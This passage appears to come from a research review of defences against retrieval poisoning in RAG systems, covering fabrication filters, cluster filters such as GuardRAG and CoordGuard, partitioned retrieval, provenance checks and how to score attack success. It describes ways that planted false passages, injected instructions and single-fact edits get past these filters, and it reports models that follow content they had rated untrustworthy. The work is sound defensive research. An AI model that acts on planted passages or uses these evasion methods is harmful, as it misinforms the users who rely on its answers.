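| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Compared with an unrelated message, the warning significantly reduced harmful actions on every model except Qwen. For Gemini and Llama, part of the reduction came from acting less often in general, since they also completed far fewer legitimate requests.

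The two studies may have had opposite results because their tasks differed. Luo and Chen's models had to recommend one of the brands on the pages, however cautious they were, while Kanaan and colleagues' models could decline to act. Kanaan and colleagues also warned their models about the kind of fraud that many of the notices resembled, whereas an operator who adds a general safety prompt usually won't know what false claim to expect. A warned assistant answering the grapefruit question might tell the user to ask a pharmacist, if its instructions allow that. If it must answer yes or no, the warning may not help it choose.

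An extra check can also reduce harmful actions. In all the tests behind the table, the model rated the notice's credibility before it received the request. When Kanaan and colleagues left out the rating step, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points.

But without a warning, the five models still acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Reminding them of the rating reduced harmful actions by 16 percentage points on average. A guard that labels suspicious passages instead of removing them would keep the clean passages in place and avoid the arithmetic problem, but the model might likewise follow a planted passage despite its label.

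An attacker can also use a model's caution against the user. Shafran and colleagues' blocker documents can make a model refuse a harmless question, and Amirshahi and colleagues cite other attacks that cause refusals. A guard could give attackers another way to do this. If the system refuses to answer whenever the guard flags a retrieved passage, the attacker only has to plant a passage that the guard will flag. These refusals count as failed misinformation attacks, so the guard could appear to work while users lose access to correct answers.

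## Which filters and defences do reduce attack success?

Several defences have cut the success of planted false passages by more than half, and none of them uses a list of harms. Some have a model judge whether a passage is genuine. Others remove passages that are suspiciously alike, limit how many answers any one passage can influence, or use information about where a document came from. Each works only if the attacker's passages differ from clean ones in the feature it relies on, and most also discard useful evidence when there is no attack.

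### Asking a model whether a passage is fabricated

The clearest test of a truth filter comes from a forecasting study, *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), in which language models predicted share prices and prediction-market outcomes from news articles. For each question, another model wrote an article about an invented event that favoured the attacker's side, such as a $2.5 billion fine against Disney. The articles contained no instructions to the forecasting model, so they resemble plain misinformation.

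Zhang and Stadie's main measure is reversal, which counts only forecasts that originally opposed the attacker:

reversal = P(attacked forecast is on the attacker's side | original forecast was on the other side)

Placing one fabricated article among the five passages that the model read reversed 82% of share-price forecasts and 74% of prediction-market forecasts. But 17% of the share-price forecasts also reversed when they were run again without any article, because many were close to zero and changed sign by chance. A defence that lowers the share-price reversal rate to about 17% has therefore removed nearly all of the attack's effect on those forecasts.

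One filter uses the forecasting model itself to flag fabricated passages. The model checks each passage separately, given the current date, and the system makes its forecast without the flagged ones. The filter cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23% on 100 share-price questions, and from 67% to 17% on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark.

The filter removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles on the share-price questions, but also 34% of the genuine passages. When one passage in five was fabricated, more than half of the passages it removed were genuine. The models could not check events after their training ended, so they often labelled real news as fabricated. In a separate test, the share of genuine passages labelled as fabricated ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.

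The models were much better at comparing passages than at judging them one by one. When told that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, they identified it 94% of the time. An operator could not give them that hint, because the operator would not know how many passages an attacker had planted.

On days without an attack, the filter did not measurably reduce accuracy, but it made the forecasts less confident. Only 37% of the forecasts that had been confident enough to act on stayed that confident and on the same side. In a question-answering system, the same loss of evidence would probably lead to more refusals or vaguer answers.

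An attacker can get past this filter by changing one fact in a genuine article. Zhang and Stadie tried this with 46 articles, and the filter removed 35% of the edited ones, almost the same as its 34% for genuine passages. This is the equal-score problem again, with recall falling to the false positive rate. The edited articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts both with and without the filter. The filter still helps, because an attacker who switches from invented articles to edited ones to evade it loses more than half of the attack's effect.

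A filter's effect also depends on what the model is asked to judge. One of the forecasting systems in the study graded each passage as correct, ambiguous or incorrect and dropped the incorrect ones. The fabricated article still reversed 84% of the system's opposing forecasts, about the same as for systems without grading. Such grades usually reflect whether a passage helps answer the question, so a well-written fabrication can still get a good grade.

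A truth filter, like a guard model that has learned the relevant fact, might do better on the grapefruit question than on recent news or a company's internal documents.

### Small gates and entailment checks

Having a large model read every passage is slow and expensive. In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) tested cheaper decision models, which score a fixed set of answers to a question about a text instead of writing a reply. Their best model, Kev-4B, took 76 milliseconds per passage. It scored each passage on whether it gave instructions to an AI and whether it was filler or written to mislead.

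The larger of their two tests used 1,000 forum-style pages with planted instructions, some visible and some hidden in the page's code. The researchers first applied standard mitigations, which were stripping hidden elements, normalising unusual characters and asking the model to cite its sources. They then added the gate at three thresholds (lower is stricter). The table shows attack success in percent, counting only questions for which the retriever returned the attack page.

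| Defence | All planted instructions | Visible instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43 |
| Mitigations | 13.6 | 42 |
| Mitigations and gate, threshold 0.70 | 10.1 | 37 |
| Mitigations and gate, threshold 0.50 | 5.7 | 25 |
| Mitigations and gate, threshold 0.35 | 2.9 | 13 |

The mitigations did almost nothing against visible instructions, so the fall from 42% to 13% is due to the gate. At its strictest threshold, 0.35, the gate also wrongly dropped 27.4% of the harmless pages with instructions for human readers, such as how-to posts, compared with 2.2% at 0.50. None of these results apply to the grapefruit leaflets, which contain no instructions to an AI.

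The other test is closer to misinformation. For each of 200 MS-MARCO questions, the researchers mixed 10 original passages with 20 clickbait documents written by a language model. Without a gate, accuracy fell from 84% to 28%. When the gate screened all 30 documents before the system chose its top 10, accuracy was 83% at a threshold of 0.50 and 73% at 0.70.

The gate scored 96% of the clickbait documents above 0.70, but only 1.2% of the original passages. Clickbait has a recognisable style, so the gate may have detected that rather than false content. A planted leaflet written in the even tone of a genuine one would probably score like an original passage. The researchers also measured the system's accuracy, not how often it gave an answer chosen by an attacker.

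Giri and colleagues, whose entailment score alone detected no poisoned samples, combined it with other checks to produce a trust score:

T = 0.40 F + 0.35 C + 0.25 (1 − P)

F measures how well the documents support the answer, C measures how consistent the documents are with one another, and P measures how suspicious they look. P is based on five checks, including ones for phrases that override instructions, unusual formatting and passages unlike the rest. If P is above 0.70, the agent lowers T further, by up to 40%. It flags a sample as poisoned when the final score is below 0.5.

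On a mixture of attacks, the agent caught 40% of the poisoned samples without a single false alarm. With only about 15 poisoned samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 64%. The average also hides large differences between types of attack:

| Change to the document | Recall |
|---|---|
| Added instruction | 100% |
| Added statement that contradicts the text | 53% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20% |
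| Name or number replaced | 0% |

A wrong date or dose is an example of the attack in the last row of the table. Retrieving more documents did not improve recall on the mixture, and no other choice of weights did better overall. Giri and colleagues describe 40% as the upper limit for checks of this kind, because replacing a fact leaves no visible trace in the text. They suggest checking claims against an outside source but have not tested this.

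The agent did worse in other domains. On 40 secure-coding rules, its recall on mixed attacks was 8%. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it was right about 73% of samples, while a system that trusted everything would have been right about 85%. Giri and colleagues measured only detection, so the effect on attack success is unknown.

### Limiting how far one passage can reach

A defence can also limit how many answers a planted passage can influence, without judging the passage. RobustRAG, a published method, does this by having the model answer the question once for each retrieved passage, using only that passage, and then combining the answers. In the grapefruit case, the three clean leaflets would lead to "no" and the two planted ones to "yes", so a majority vote would give the correct answer.

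The vote is less reliable when clean passages don't lead to the same answer. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, planted three passages per question in a test on Natural Questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model and five retrieved passages. With RobustRAG, the attack succeeded 23% of the time when one of the five was planted, 52% with two and 59% with three. Two planted passages can win the vote because the three clean ones may give three different answers, or none.

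Zhang and Stadie adapted the idea for forecasting. Their method, partitioned retrieval, splits the news archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each, and reports the median. A single fabricated article can appear in only one part, so it can affect only one forecast.

Partitioning reduced reversal from 82% to 14% on the share-price questions. The comparison favours partitioning, because the researchers put the article in front of all eight runs of the undefended system but only one run of the partitioned system. When the systems did their own searches on ForecastBench, reversal was 22% for an undefended forecaster that searched once and 14% with partitioning, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

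Averaging many forecasts does not give the same protection if they all draw on the same archive. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two commercial forecasting systems, which average eight or ten separately researched forecasts. The extra searching made these systems more exposed. At least one searcher found the fabricated article in about 90% of attacked runs, compared with 17% for a system that searched once.

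An attacker can defeat partitioning by planting several articles. Four articles that described the same invented event from different angles raised the reversal rate with partitions from 15% to 38%. The rate was 33% in the same eight runs without partitions, so the partitions no longer helped.

Zhang and Stadie then applied the fabrication filter inside each of the eight parts. The table shows the reversal rates, in percent, when the systems did their own searches.

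| Planted articles | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filter |
|---|---|---|
| One invented | 15 | 11 |
| Four invented, from different angles | 38 | 11 |
| Four copies of an edited genuine article | 17 | 7 |
| Sixteen copies of an edited genuine article | 26 | 18 |

Combining the filter with partitions almost eliminated the effect of four articles, since 9% of forecasts reversed even when the undefended eight-run system was run twice without an attack. The filter removed invented articles, and the partitions limited the reach of edited ones. However, sixteen edited copies got past the filter often enough to influence many of the medians. That result comes from 42 questions and has a wide margin of error.

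The combination discarded 39% of genuine passages and used 48 model calls for each forecast instead of one. It also requires the operator to control the archive and split it, which can't be done for a system that searches the open web.

Cordon-MAS, which also relies on separation, had the lowest attack success in its own study's comparison. Its mean attack success across five datasets was 2.1%, compared with 27.5% without a defence, 26.0% with TrustRAG and 14.3% with RobustRAG. The study reports that a model can detect a contradiction in its sources and still repeat the false claim.

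Zhang and Stadie saw the same behaviour when they planted two articles pointing in opposite directions. The model's written explanation mentioned the conflict in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction. In one of the rebuilt commercial systems, a supervising model noted in 29% of attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. The supervising model rarely changed the forecast, because the system allowed it to only when it was highly confident. Helping a model to spot conflicts may therefore achieve little unless the system also has a rule for handling them.

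### Removing passages that agree too closely

An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually makes them all support the same answer. These passages tend to have similar meanings even when worded differently, so their vectors form a tight cluster. TrustRAG uses K-means, a standard method for sorting vectors into groups, to find and remove such clusters. A second stage compares the remaining passages with what the model learned in training.

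GuardRAG also removes clusters, in three steps. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and deletes near-identical copies. It then groups the rest, using a distance threshold that it sets separately for each question. Finally, it gives each cluster C of at least three passages a suspicion score and removes the cluster with the highest score:

suspicion(C) = relevance to the question × log(number of passages + 1) / spread of the cluster

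With five PoisonedRAG passages per question, the defence lowered attack success on Llama-2-13B from 77–87% to 2–8%, depending on the dataset, and on GPT-4o from 23–40% to 0–8%. Most of the benefit came from removing clusters. In a test with three planted passages, retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered attack success only from 76% to 74%, while removing clusters from the original five lowered it to 8%.

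The score does not depend on whether the passages are true. Several honest sources that report the same fact are also relevant, numerous and close in meaning, so the filter can remove them too. In the GuardRAG tests, when reworded versions of correct passages were added to questions that were not under attack, the filter removed 36% of the clean passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Exact copies did not cause this problem, because the filter had already deleted them.

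The grapefruit case shows how this could help an attacker. GuardRAG can remove the three clean warnings as a cluster, but two planted leaflets are too few for it to remove. If the grouping separated warnings from reassurances, the filter would delete the warnings and leave the model with only the planted leaflets. If it put all five in one cluster, it would delete them all. Retrieving ten passages might change the groups, but the filter would still be biased against the larger group.

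Li and colleagues built a similar filter, CoordGuard. It links two passages when they are unusually similar and both relevant to the question, by comparison with the other pairs retrieved. It then scores each linked group:

score = average similarity × average relevance × log(1 + number of passages)

Any group of two or more can qualify. If the three warnings and the two planted reassuring leaflets formed separate groups, equally similar and equally relevant, the warnings would score about 1.26 times as high (log 4 / log 3), and CoordGuard would remove them too.

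One version always removes the highest-scoring group, and the other removes it only when its score is unusually high compared with scores from clean questions. The table shows results on Natural Questions in percent. Attack success counts only questions for which the retriever returned at least one planted passage.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 32.8 |
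| RobustRAG | 51.2 | 21.6 |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 31.3 | 29.9 |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 27.0 | 21.7 |
| CoordGuard, only for unusually high scores | 33.1 | 31.5 |
| CoordGuard, always | 16.7 | 19.2 |

The version of CoordGuard that always filters stopped the most attacks but reduced the system's accuracy on clean questions by more than a third. Little of the benefit of retrieval remained, since the model answered 15.5% of questions correctly with no documents. The filter removed a group of passages on about 90% of clean questions. In 80% of the cases where it lowered accuracy, it had grouped together and removed the passages that contained the answer.

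Choosing the right passages to remove matters more than removing many. Removing the same number of passages at random still let the attack succeed 47% of the time. The loss of accuracy when there is no attack also depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, CoordGuard lowered attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and reduced accuracy without an attack by only 1.6 points.

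Cluster filters are less effective against a single planted passage than against several. In a test where Li and colleagues varied only the number of planted passages, the attack got past CoordGuard 21% of the time with one passage and 7% to 8% of the time with two or three. A single planted passage has no other planted passages to cluster with, although the filter may still remove it along with clean passages that resemble it. The CorruptRAG-AK attack needs only one planted passage.

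Defences can respond to agreement between passages in opposite ways. SeCon-RAG, another published defence, divides the passages into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one. In Li and colleagues' test, which used coordinated passages, it often kept the attacker's cluster. The attack succeeded 41% of the time with SeCon-RAG and 15% with CoordGuard. SeCon-RAG's rule would work better than CoordGuard's if several honest sources agreed and the attacker had planted only one passage.

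### What refilling recovers

Removing planted passages does not by itself give the model the right answer. In 1,945 cases where the attack had succeeded without a defence, Li and colleagues compared CoordGuard alone with a version that replaced the removed passages with the next most relevant ones from the retriever's list.

| Outcome | Filter alone | Filter and refill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 21.0% | 40.2% |
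| Attacker's answer | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| A different wrong answer | 60.8% | 50.1% |
| No answer | 6.0% | 1.4% |

Without refilling, the filter mostly replaced the attacker's wrong answer with another wrong answer. This would be a large improvement as measured by attack success, but the user would still be misinformed. Refilling nearly doubled the share of correct answers.

Refilling also helped when there was no attack. On clean questions where CoordGuard had removed a group of honest passages, accuracy rose from 14.5% with the filter alone to 27.9% with refilling. This was higher than the 21.9% without any filter, perhaps because the replacement passages covered a wider range of material.

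These results depend on the replacement passages containing no planted text. In the main test, the lower part of the list had none, because the researchers had added planted passages only to the top 50 results. When they returned the removed passages to the replacement pool, refilling by relevance brought planted text back 76% of the time. A rule that avoided text similar to the removed passages reduced this to 10%, but in the main test it recovered hardly more correct answers than the filter alone.

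In Ghadamyari and Habibi's clickbait test, a gate that screened only the top ten documents, without refilling the places of those it removed, left an average of 0.8 documents per question. Very little clickbait reached the model, but accuracy was 23%, compared with 28% without a gate. Screening the whole pool before choosing the top ten raised accuracy to 83%. The difference was smaller when only a third of the pool was clickbait, with accuracy at 78% without refilling and 84% with it.

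### Using the source of a document

Filters based on provenance, the record of where a document came from, don't depend on judging its text. If an assistant used only leaflets from a medicines regulator, an attacker would have to get the false grapefruit leaflets into the regulator's collection.

The thesis on construction regulations tested a provenance filter in LightRAG, a retrieval system that builds a graph of the people, things and rules in its documents. A language model writes a description of each item, and LightRAG can retrieve these descriptions as well as the original text. According to the thesis, false content got past the filter through the descriptions. This is a risk in any system that summarises its sources. If a description combines text from a trusted and an untrusted document, blocking the untrusted document will not remove its claims from the description. To prevent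 this, the system would have to record the source of each statement or build the graph only after filtering.

Source labels can also mark an attacker's text as trustworthy. In Zhang and Stadie's study, the attacker could publish through paid press-release services. A list of approved news sources might well include these services, but Zhang and Stadie did not test such a list. Provenance checks protect best when few people can publish to the approved source, as with a regulator's database, and much less when an approved site publishes material from outsiders.

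### How these signals differ from a list of harms

Recall and the false positive rate let readers compare these defences with a guard model. The last column of the table gives the factor from the earlier formula, (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate). Lower values favour clean text.

| Filter and planted text | Recall | False positive rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, promotional product listings | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
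| Fabrication judge, invented news | 0.997 | 0.34 | 0.005 |
| Fabrication judge, genuine news with one fact changed | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GuardRAG, five PoisonedRAG passages on MS-MARCO | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Kev-4B gate at 0.70, clickbait | 0.96 | 0.012 | 0.04 |

A guard model with a hazard taxonomy barely changes the proportion of planted to clean passages, because both fall into the same categories. The other filters do well when the attack has some other detectable feature, such as an unfamiliar event, a cluster of similar passages or a clickbait style. A guard further trained on known attacks also relies on such differences. Only the fabrication judge tries to assess truth, and it did no better than the hazard-taxonomy guard when a single fact was wrong.

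The table gives attack success in percent. Its rows come from different tests, so they do not show which filter is best. Several teams tested TrustRAG and RobustRAG, and their results show how much attack success depends on the test setting. The TrustRAG figures from Li and colleagues are for its first stage only.

| Test | No defence | TrustRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon-MAS, mean of five datasets | 27.5 | 26.0 | 14.3 |
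| Li and colleagues, Natural Questions | 57.6 | 31.3 | 51.2 |
| Li and colleagues, HotpotQA | 73.5 | 42.9 | 75.1 |
| GuardRAG, HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 32 | – | 30 |
| GuardRAG, HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B | 74 | – | 33 |

RobustRAG did much better than TrustRAG in the Cordon-MAS study and much worse in both of Li and colleagues' tests. In the GuardRAG study, it more than halved attack success on Llama-2-13B but made almost no difference on GPT-4o, where attack success was already lower. The teams also planted and retrieved different numbers of passages. Li and colleagues left out questions for which the retriever returned no planted passage, while the GuardRAG team counted every question. Comparing Cordon-MAS's 2.1% with CoordGuard's 16.7% therefore doesn't show which defence is stronger.

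## What comparison shows whether a filter helped?

To find out whether a filter helped, a tester needs to compare four answers to each question, from clean and attacked retrieval, each with and without the filter. The attack success rates in the last table come only from the attacked runs. The result also depends on how the tester recognises the attacker's answer and which questions they count. In one study, rescoring the same saved answers made a defence that had seemed useless come out as the best of three.

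### The four runs

Dahal and Xiong set out this design in *Prevented is Not Protected*. For each question they fix the attacker's answer, the language model and its settings, so that only the retrieved passages and the defence change. Each run produces a rate r, the share of questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer.

| Retrieval | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | r_c0 | r_c1 |
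| Attacked | r_p0 | r_p1 |

Each run shows something that the other three cannot.

The clean run without a filter shows which errors the model makes without an attack. Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 60 of 100 responses to HotpotQA questions when each question had one planted passage. In 14 of those 60 cases, the same answer had also appeared when every passage was clean. On Natural Questions, this happened in only 2 of 64 cases.

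Running the attack without a filter shows how strong the attack was. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, an attack succeeded only 15.7% of the time with no defence, so a provenance filter had few errors to prevent. With the filter, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time.

The clean run with the filter shows how much the filter hurts honest users. The thesis also tested a layer that withholds any answer it can't confirm from the cited evidence. On questions the attacker had not targeted, this layer cut the share of correct answers from 90% to 15%.

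Without the attacked run with the filter, a tester can't tell what the system would have answered, as in Giri and colleagues' detection test.

### Prevented and introduced errors

A defence prevents an error when the attacked system gives the attacker's answer without it but not with it. It introduces an error when the reverse happens, for instance because it removed the clean passages that had protected the answer. If P and J are the shares of all questions with prevented and introduced errors, then

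N = P − J = r_p0 − r_p1

H = r_c1 − r_c0

Γ = (r_p0 − r_c0) − (r_p1 − r_c1) = N + H

N is the net reduction in the attacker's answers under attack, and H is the increase in those answers on clean retrieval, so a positive N is good and a positive H is bad. Γ measures how far the defence narrows the gap between attacked and clean retrieval.

Dahal and Xiong used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages per question and PoisonedRAG's planted passages. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered the questions. They tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and the KeywordAgg form of RobustRAG, as well as a prompt that only told the model to be careful with unreliable evidence. In the results below, an answer counts against the system if it contains the attacker's answer as a string.

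With five planted passages per HotpotQA question, 96 undefended answers contained the attacker's answer. TrustRAG prevented 65 of these errors and introduced one, leaving 32. N is therefore 64 percentage points (95% confidence interval 55 to 73). But on clean retrieval, TrustRAG raised the count from 17 to 29, so H is 12 and Γ is 76. Γ is larger than N because TrustRAG did worse on clean questions than the undefended system.

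The problem is that a defence can narrow the gap by improving the attacked answers or by making the clean ones worse, and Γ adds the two effects together as if both were benefits. The table shows how this affected the tests with one planted passage, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Dataset and defence | Attacker's answers, before → after | N | H | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, KeywordAgg | 60 → 60 | 0 (−10 to 9) | −10 (−17 to −3) | −10 (−25 to 3) |
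| HotpotQA, cautious prompt | 60 → 72 | −12 (−21 to −4) | −13 (−20 to −6) | −25 (−39 to −13) |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60 → 60 | 0 (−12 to 13) | 12 (5 to 21) | 12 (4 to 22) |
| Natural Questions, KeywordAgg | 64 → 42 | 22 (15 to 28) | 1 (0 to 3) | 23 (16 to 29) |
| Natural Questions, cautious prompt | 64 → 70 | −6 (−14 to 1) | −1 (−4 to 2) | −7 (−16 to 1) |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 64 → 46 | 18 (10 to 26) | 9 (6 to 12) | 27 (18 to 36) |

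On HotpotQA, TrustRAG's Γ of 12 comes entirely from extra errors on clean questions. KeywordAgg's Γ is negative because it reduced errors on clean questions, which is an improvement. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG ranks above KeywordAgg by Γ, although KeywordAgg stopped more attacks and did less harm on clean retrieval.

The cautious prompt raised the count on both datasets, though the interval for Natural Questions includes zero. Luo and Chen's sceptical prompt had a similar effect on product recommendations. The prompt made almost no difference with five planted passages.

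The number of successful attacks on HotpotQA stayed at 60 with TrustRAG because the filter prevented 20 errors and introduced 20 others. A tester who reran only the 60 successful attacks would report that TrustRAG had stopped a third of them and miss the 20 new errors. Comparing success rates over all 100 questions avoids this mistake, since the difference between the two attacked runs is N. But this comparison shows only the net change, not the 40 answers that changed.

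Dahal and Xiong also removed planted passages and asked the model again, to find out what each answer depended on. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, 46 answers were newly wrong under attack, and 45 of these no longer contained the attacker's answer after the removal. With five planted passages, at least one of them was enough by itself to produce the attacker's answer in all 96 cases. A filter that misses one of the five might therefore achieve little. However, the planted passages had filled all five slots, so the single passage was tested without any clean text alongside it.

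In a variant called split-knowledge, the planted passage was meant to mislead only when combined with genuine evidence. Without TrustRAG, the attacker's answer appeared for 27 of 311 questions, but only seven of these needed both the planted passage and the genuine evidence. TrustRAG suppressed six of those seven, but it raised the total number of questions with the attacker's answer from 27 to 37.

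### What counts as the attacker's answer

All the counts so far rely on string matching, which cannot distinguish an answer that repeats a falsehood from one that rejects it. *PURPOSE* (2026) provides a useful example, a question about the year the first underwater cable was laid beneath the English Channel. The correct answer is 1850, and the attacker's is 1851. The table applies three scoring rules to five answers invented for illustration.

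| Answer | Contains "1851" | Contains "1851" but not "1850" | Judge model asked whether the answer endorses 1851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1851." | Success | Success | Success |
| "One source says 1851, but it is wrong. The year was 1850." | Success | Failure | Failure |
| "One source says 1851, but I can't confirm it." | Success | Success | Failure |
| "Both 1850 and 1851 are correct, depending on the definition." | Success | Failure | Depends on its instructions |
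| "The year used to be given as 1850, but is now known to be 1851." | Success | Failure | Success |

A careful human reader should agree with the last column. The simplest rule counts every mention of the false answer as a success for the attacker. The stricter string rule, which *ProGRank* (2026) uses, handles a plain rejection correctly but misses attacks that present the truth as outdated. The thesis tested three invented amendments to building regulations. All 18 answers repeated the false value as current, but the strict rule counted none of them as a success. One answer, for example, gave the genuine stair width of 800 mm and then said an amendment had changed it to 900 mm.

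String rules can also match by accident. "Safe" is part of "unsafe", so a rule that looked for "safe" in the grapefruit case would count a correct warning as a successful attack.

Evaluations need to state explicitly whether a hedged answer counts as a successful attack. *PURPOSE* uses a judge that labels each answer as supporting the correct answer, supporting the attacker's, treating both as plausible, or neither. It tested its attack on Natural Questions against a defence in which several model instances debate the passages. On questions where the retriever returned the planted passage, the attack succeeded 26.7% of the time if hedged answers counted as failures and 46.7% if they counted as successes.

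Dahal and Xiong rescored their saved answers with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows how many answers out of 100 counted as the attacker's under each rule. The number of further answers that the judge marked as uncertain is in brackets.

| Test | Scoring | No defence | KeywordAgg | Cautious prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one planted | String | 60 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
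| | Judge | 35 (9) | 34 (13) | 61 (10) | 11 (10) |
| HotpotQA, five planted | String | 96 | 91 | 94 | 32 |
| | Judge | 77 (10) | 58 (17) | 76 (19) | 9 (6) |
| Natural Questions, one planted | String | 64 | 42 | 70 | 46 |
| | Judge | 42 (11) | 20 (13) | 55 (13) | 7 (11) |
| Natural Questions, five planted | String | 92 | 82 | 92 | 14 |
| | Judge | 59 (25) | 47 (13) | 65 (29) | 2 (9) |

With one planted passage on HotpotQA, TrustRAG seems to have no effect under string matching but cuts endorsements from 35 to 11 under the judge. Even if all ten uncertain answers were endorsements, the total would be only 21. TrustRAG's explanations tend to be long (median about 170 words on clean questions), which leaves more room to mention the false answer while rejecting it. The cautious prompt looks worse under the judge, with endorsements rising from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

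The researchers also read all 40 pairs of answers in which TrustRAG had changed the string label in that HotpotQA test. They confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented errors but only 6 of the 20 introduced errors. In the other 14 cases labeled as introduced errors, the answer mentioned the attacker's claim while questioning or rejecting it. That leaves a net improvement of 10, smaller than the judge's 24. The review probably missed some improvements because it excluded answers that contained the false claim in both runs but endorsed it only in the undefended one.

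String matching doesn't always mislead. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) measured PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions as 76% by string matching and 82% by human evaluation. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) scored a defence with both string matching and a judge; the values differed, but the pattern was the same. String matching is most likely to mislead when a defence makes the model discuss its sources, as TrustRAG does.

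### How far to trust the judge

Dahal and Xiong labelled 100 answers without seeing which defence had produced them, and compared their labels with the judge's. The table leaves out answers to which a label did not apply. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Label | Agreement when the judge gave a clear verdict | Kappa | Agreement when "uncertain" counts as a disagreement |
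|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the attacker's answer | 64 of 69 | 0.74 | 64 of 95 |
| Gives the correct answer | 50 of 68 | 0.40 | 50 of 98 |
| Declines to answer | 67 of 71 | 0.72 | 67 of 99 |

The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement on typical answers is probably higher. Other studies report higher figures. In *Cordon-MAS*, three annotators agreed with the judge on 98 of 100 answers, and in the other two, the judge mistook a hedged mention for an endorsement. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports 98% accuracy on 150 judgments.

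A judge's overall agreement with human labels can hide errors that matter when a defence works. On HotpotQA, the judge in *ToxicRAG* agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 answers. But only 25 of the 100 answers came from failed attacks, and the judge wrongly called 5 of those successes. If that error rate held, a perfect filter would still appear to let through 20% of attacks. With such a small sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 39%.

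*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for such errors with a sample of human labels. The standard correction uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of real successes it recognises) and specificity (the share of real failures it recognises):

corrected rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction needs separate human labels for filtered and unfiltered answers, because a filter can change how the model words its answers, which can change how often the judge makes mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge has the same error rates for every system, and notes that even a modest bias can reverse a close comparison. *CamoDocs* (2026) checked its judge against human judgments separately for each defence.

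The choice of judge also affects the result. *ProGRank* used Llama Guard 3, a hazard classifier, to label answers as attack, correct or other, so those labels need an especially careful human check.

Testers also need to save complete answers. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software kept only the first line of KeywordAgg's final response. When the researchers recovered the full responses, the HotpotQA counts rose from 23 to 60 with one planted passage and from 26 to 91 with five. The fault had made a defence with little or no effect look like one that stopped most attacks.

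### Which questions to count

Some studies, such as *GuardRAG*, calculate the rate over all attacked questions, which measures the risk to users. Others, such as *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, include only questions for which the retriever returned a planted passage, which measures how persuasive the passage is once the model reads it.

Which attack looks stronger can depend on whether success is measured over all questions or only those where the retriever returned the planted passage. *PURPOSE* compared two earlier attacks, AuthChain and PoisonedRAG, on MS-MARCO with one planted passage per question. When the retriever returned that passage, AuthChain succeeded 53% of the time and PoisonedRAG 37%, averaged over five models. But the retriever returned AuthChain's passage for only 66% of questions, compared with 98% for PoisonedRAG's. Multiplying the rates shows that the two attacks succeeded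 about equally often over all questions, with AuthChain at about 35% and PoisonedRAG at about 36%.

For a passage filter, the tester must choose the questions before the filter acts. Suppose the retriever returns a planted passage for 80 of 100 questions and the attack succeeds on 40. A filter then removes the planted passages for 40 of those 80 questions, and the attack succeeds on 20 of the other 40.

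| Questions counted | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 40% | 20% |
| Planted passage retrieved | 50% | 25% |
| Planted passage reached the model | 50% | 50% |

The filter halved the number of successful attacks, but the last row shows no benefit because it leaves out every question on which the filter worked. The same problem arises if a tester counts only questions that the system answers correctly without an attack and selects them with the filter on. The tester should select them with the filter off.

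### Correct answers, wrong answers and refusals

A tester should report refusals and other wrong answers separately, because they also lower the attack success rate. The thesis reports them separately for its provenance filter, which admits only documents on an approved list, and for the layer that withholds unconfirmed answers. The table gives percentages of attacked questions. "Other" includes incomplete answers.

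| Defence | Correct | Attacker's answer | Other | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 15.7 | 42.1 | 0.0 |
| Provenance filter | 85.7 | 2.3 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer check | 4.6 | 4.6 | 18.5 | 72.2 |
| Both | 19.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 76.9 |

With the combination, the system correctly answered fewer than a fifth of all attacked questions, less than half as many as with no defence. The combination would still rank first if defences were compared only on attack success. It would also have looked good if the thesis had reported accuracy only for answered questions, because 84% of those answers were correct.

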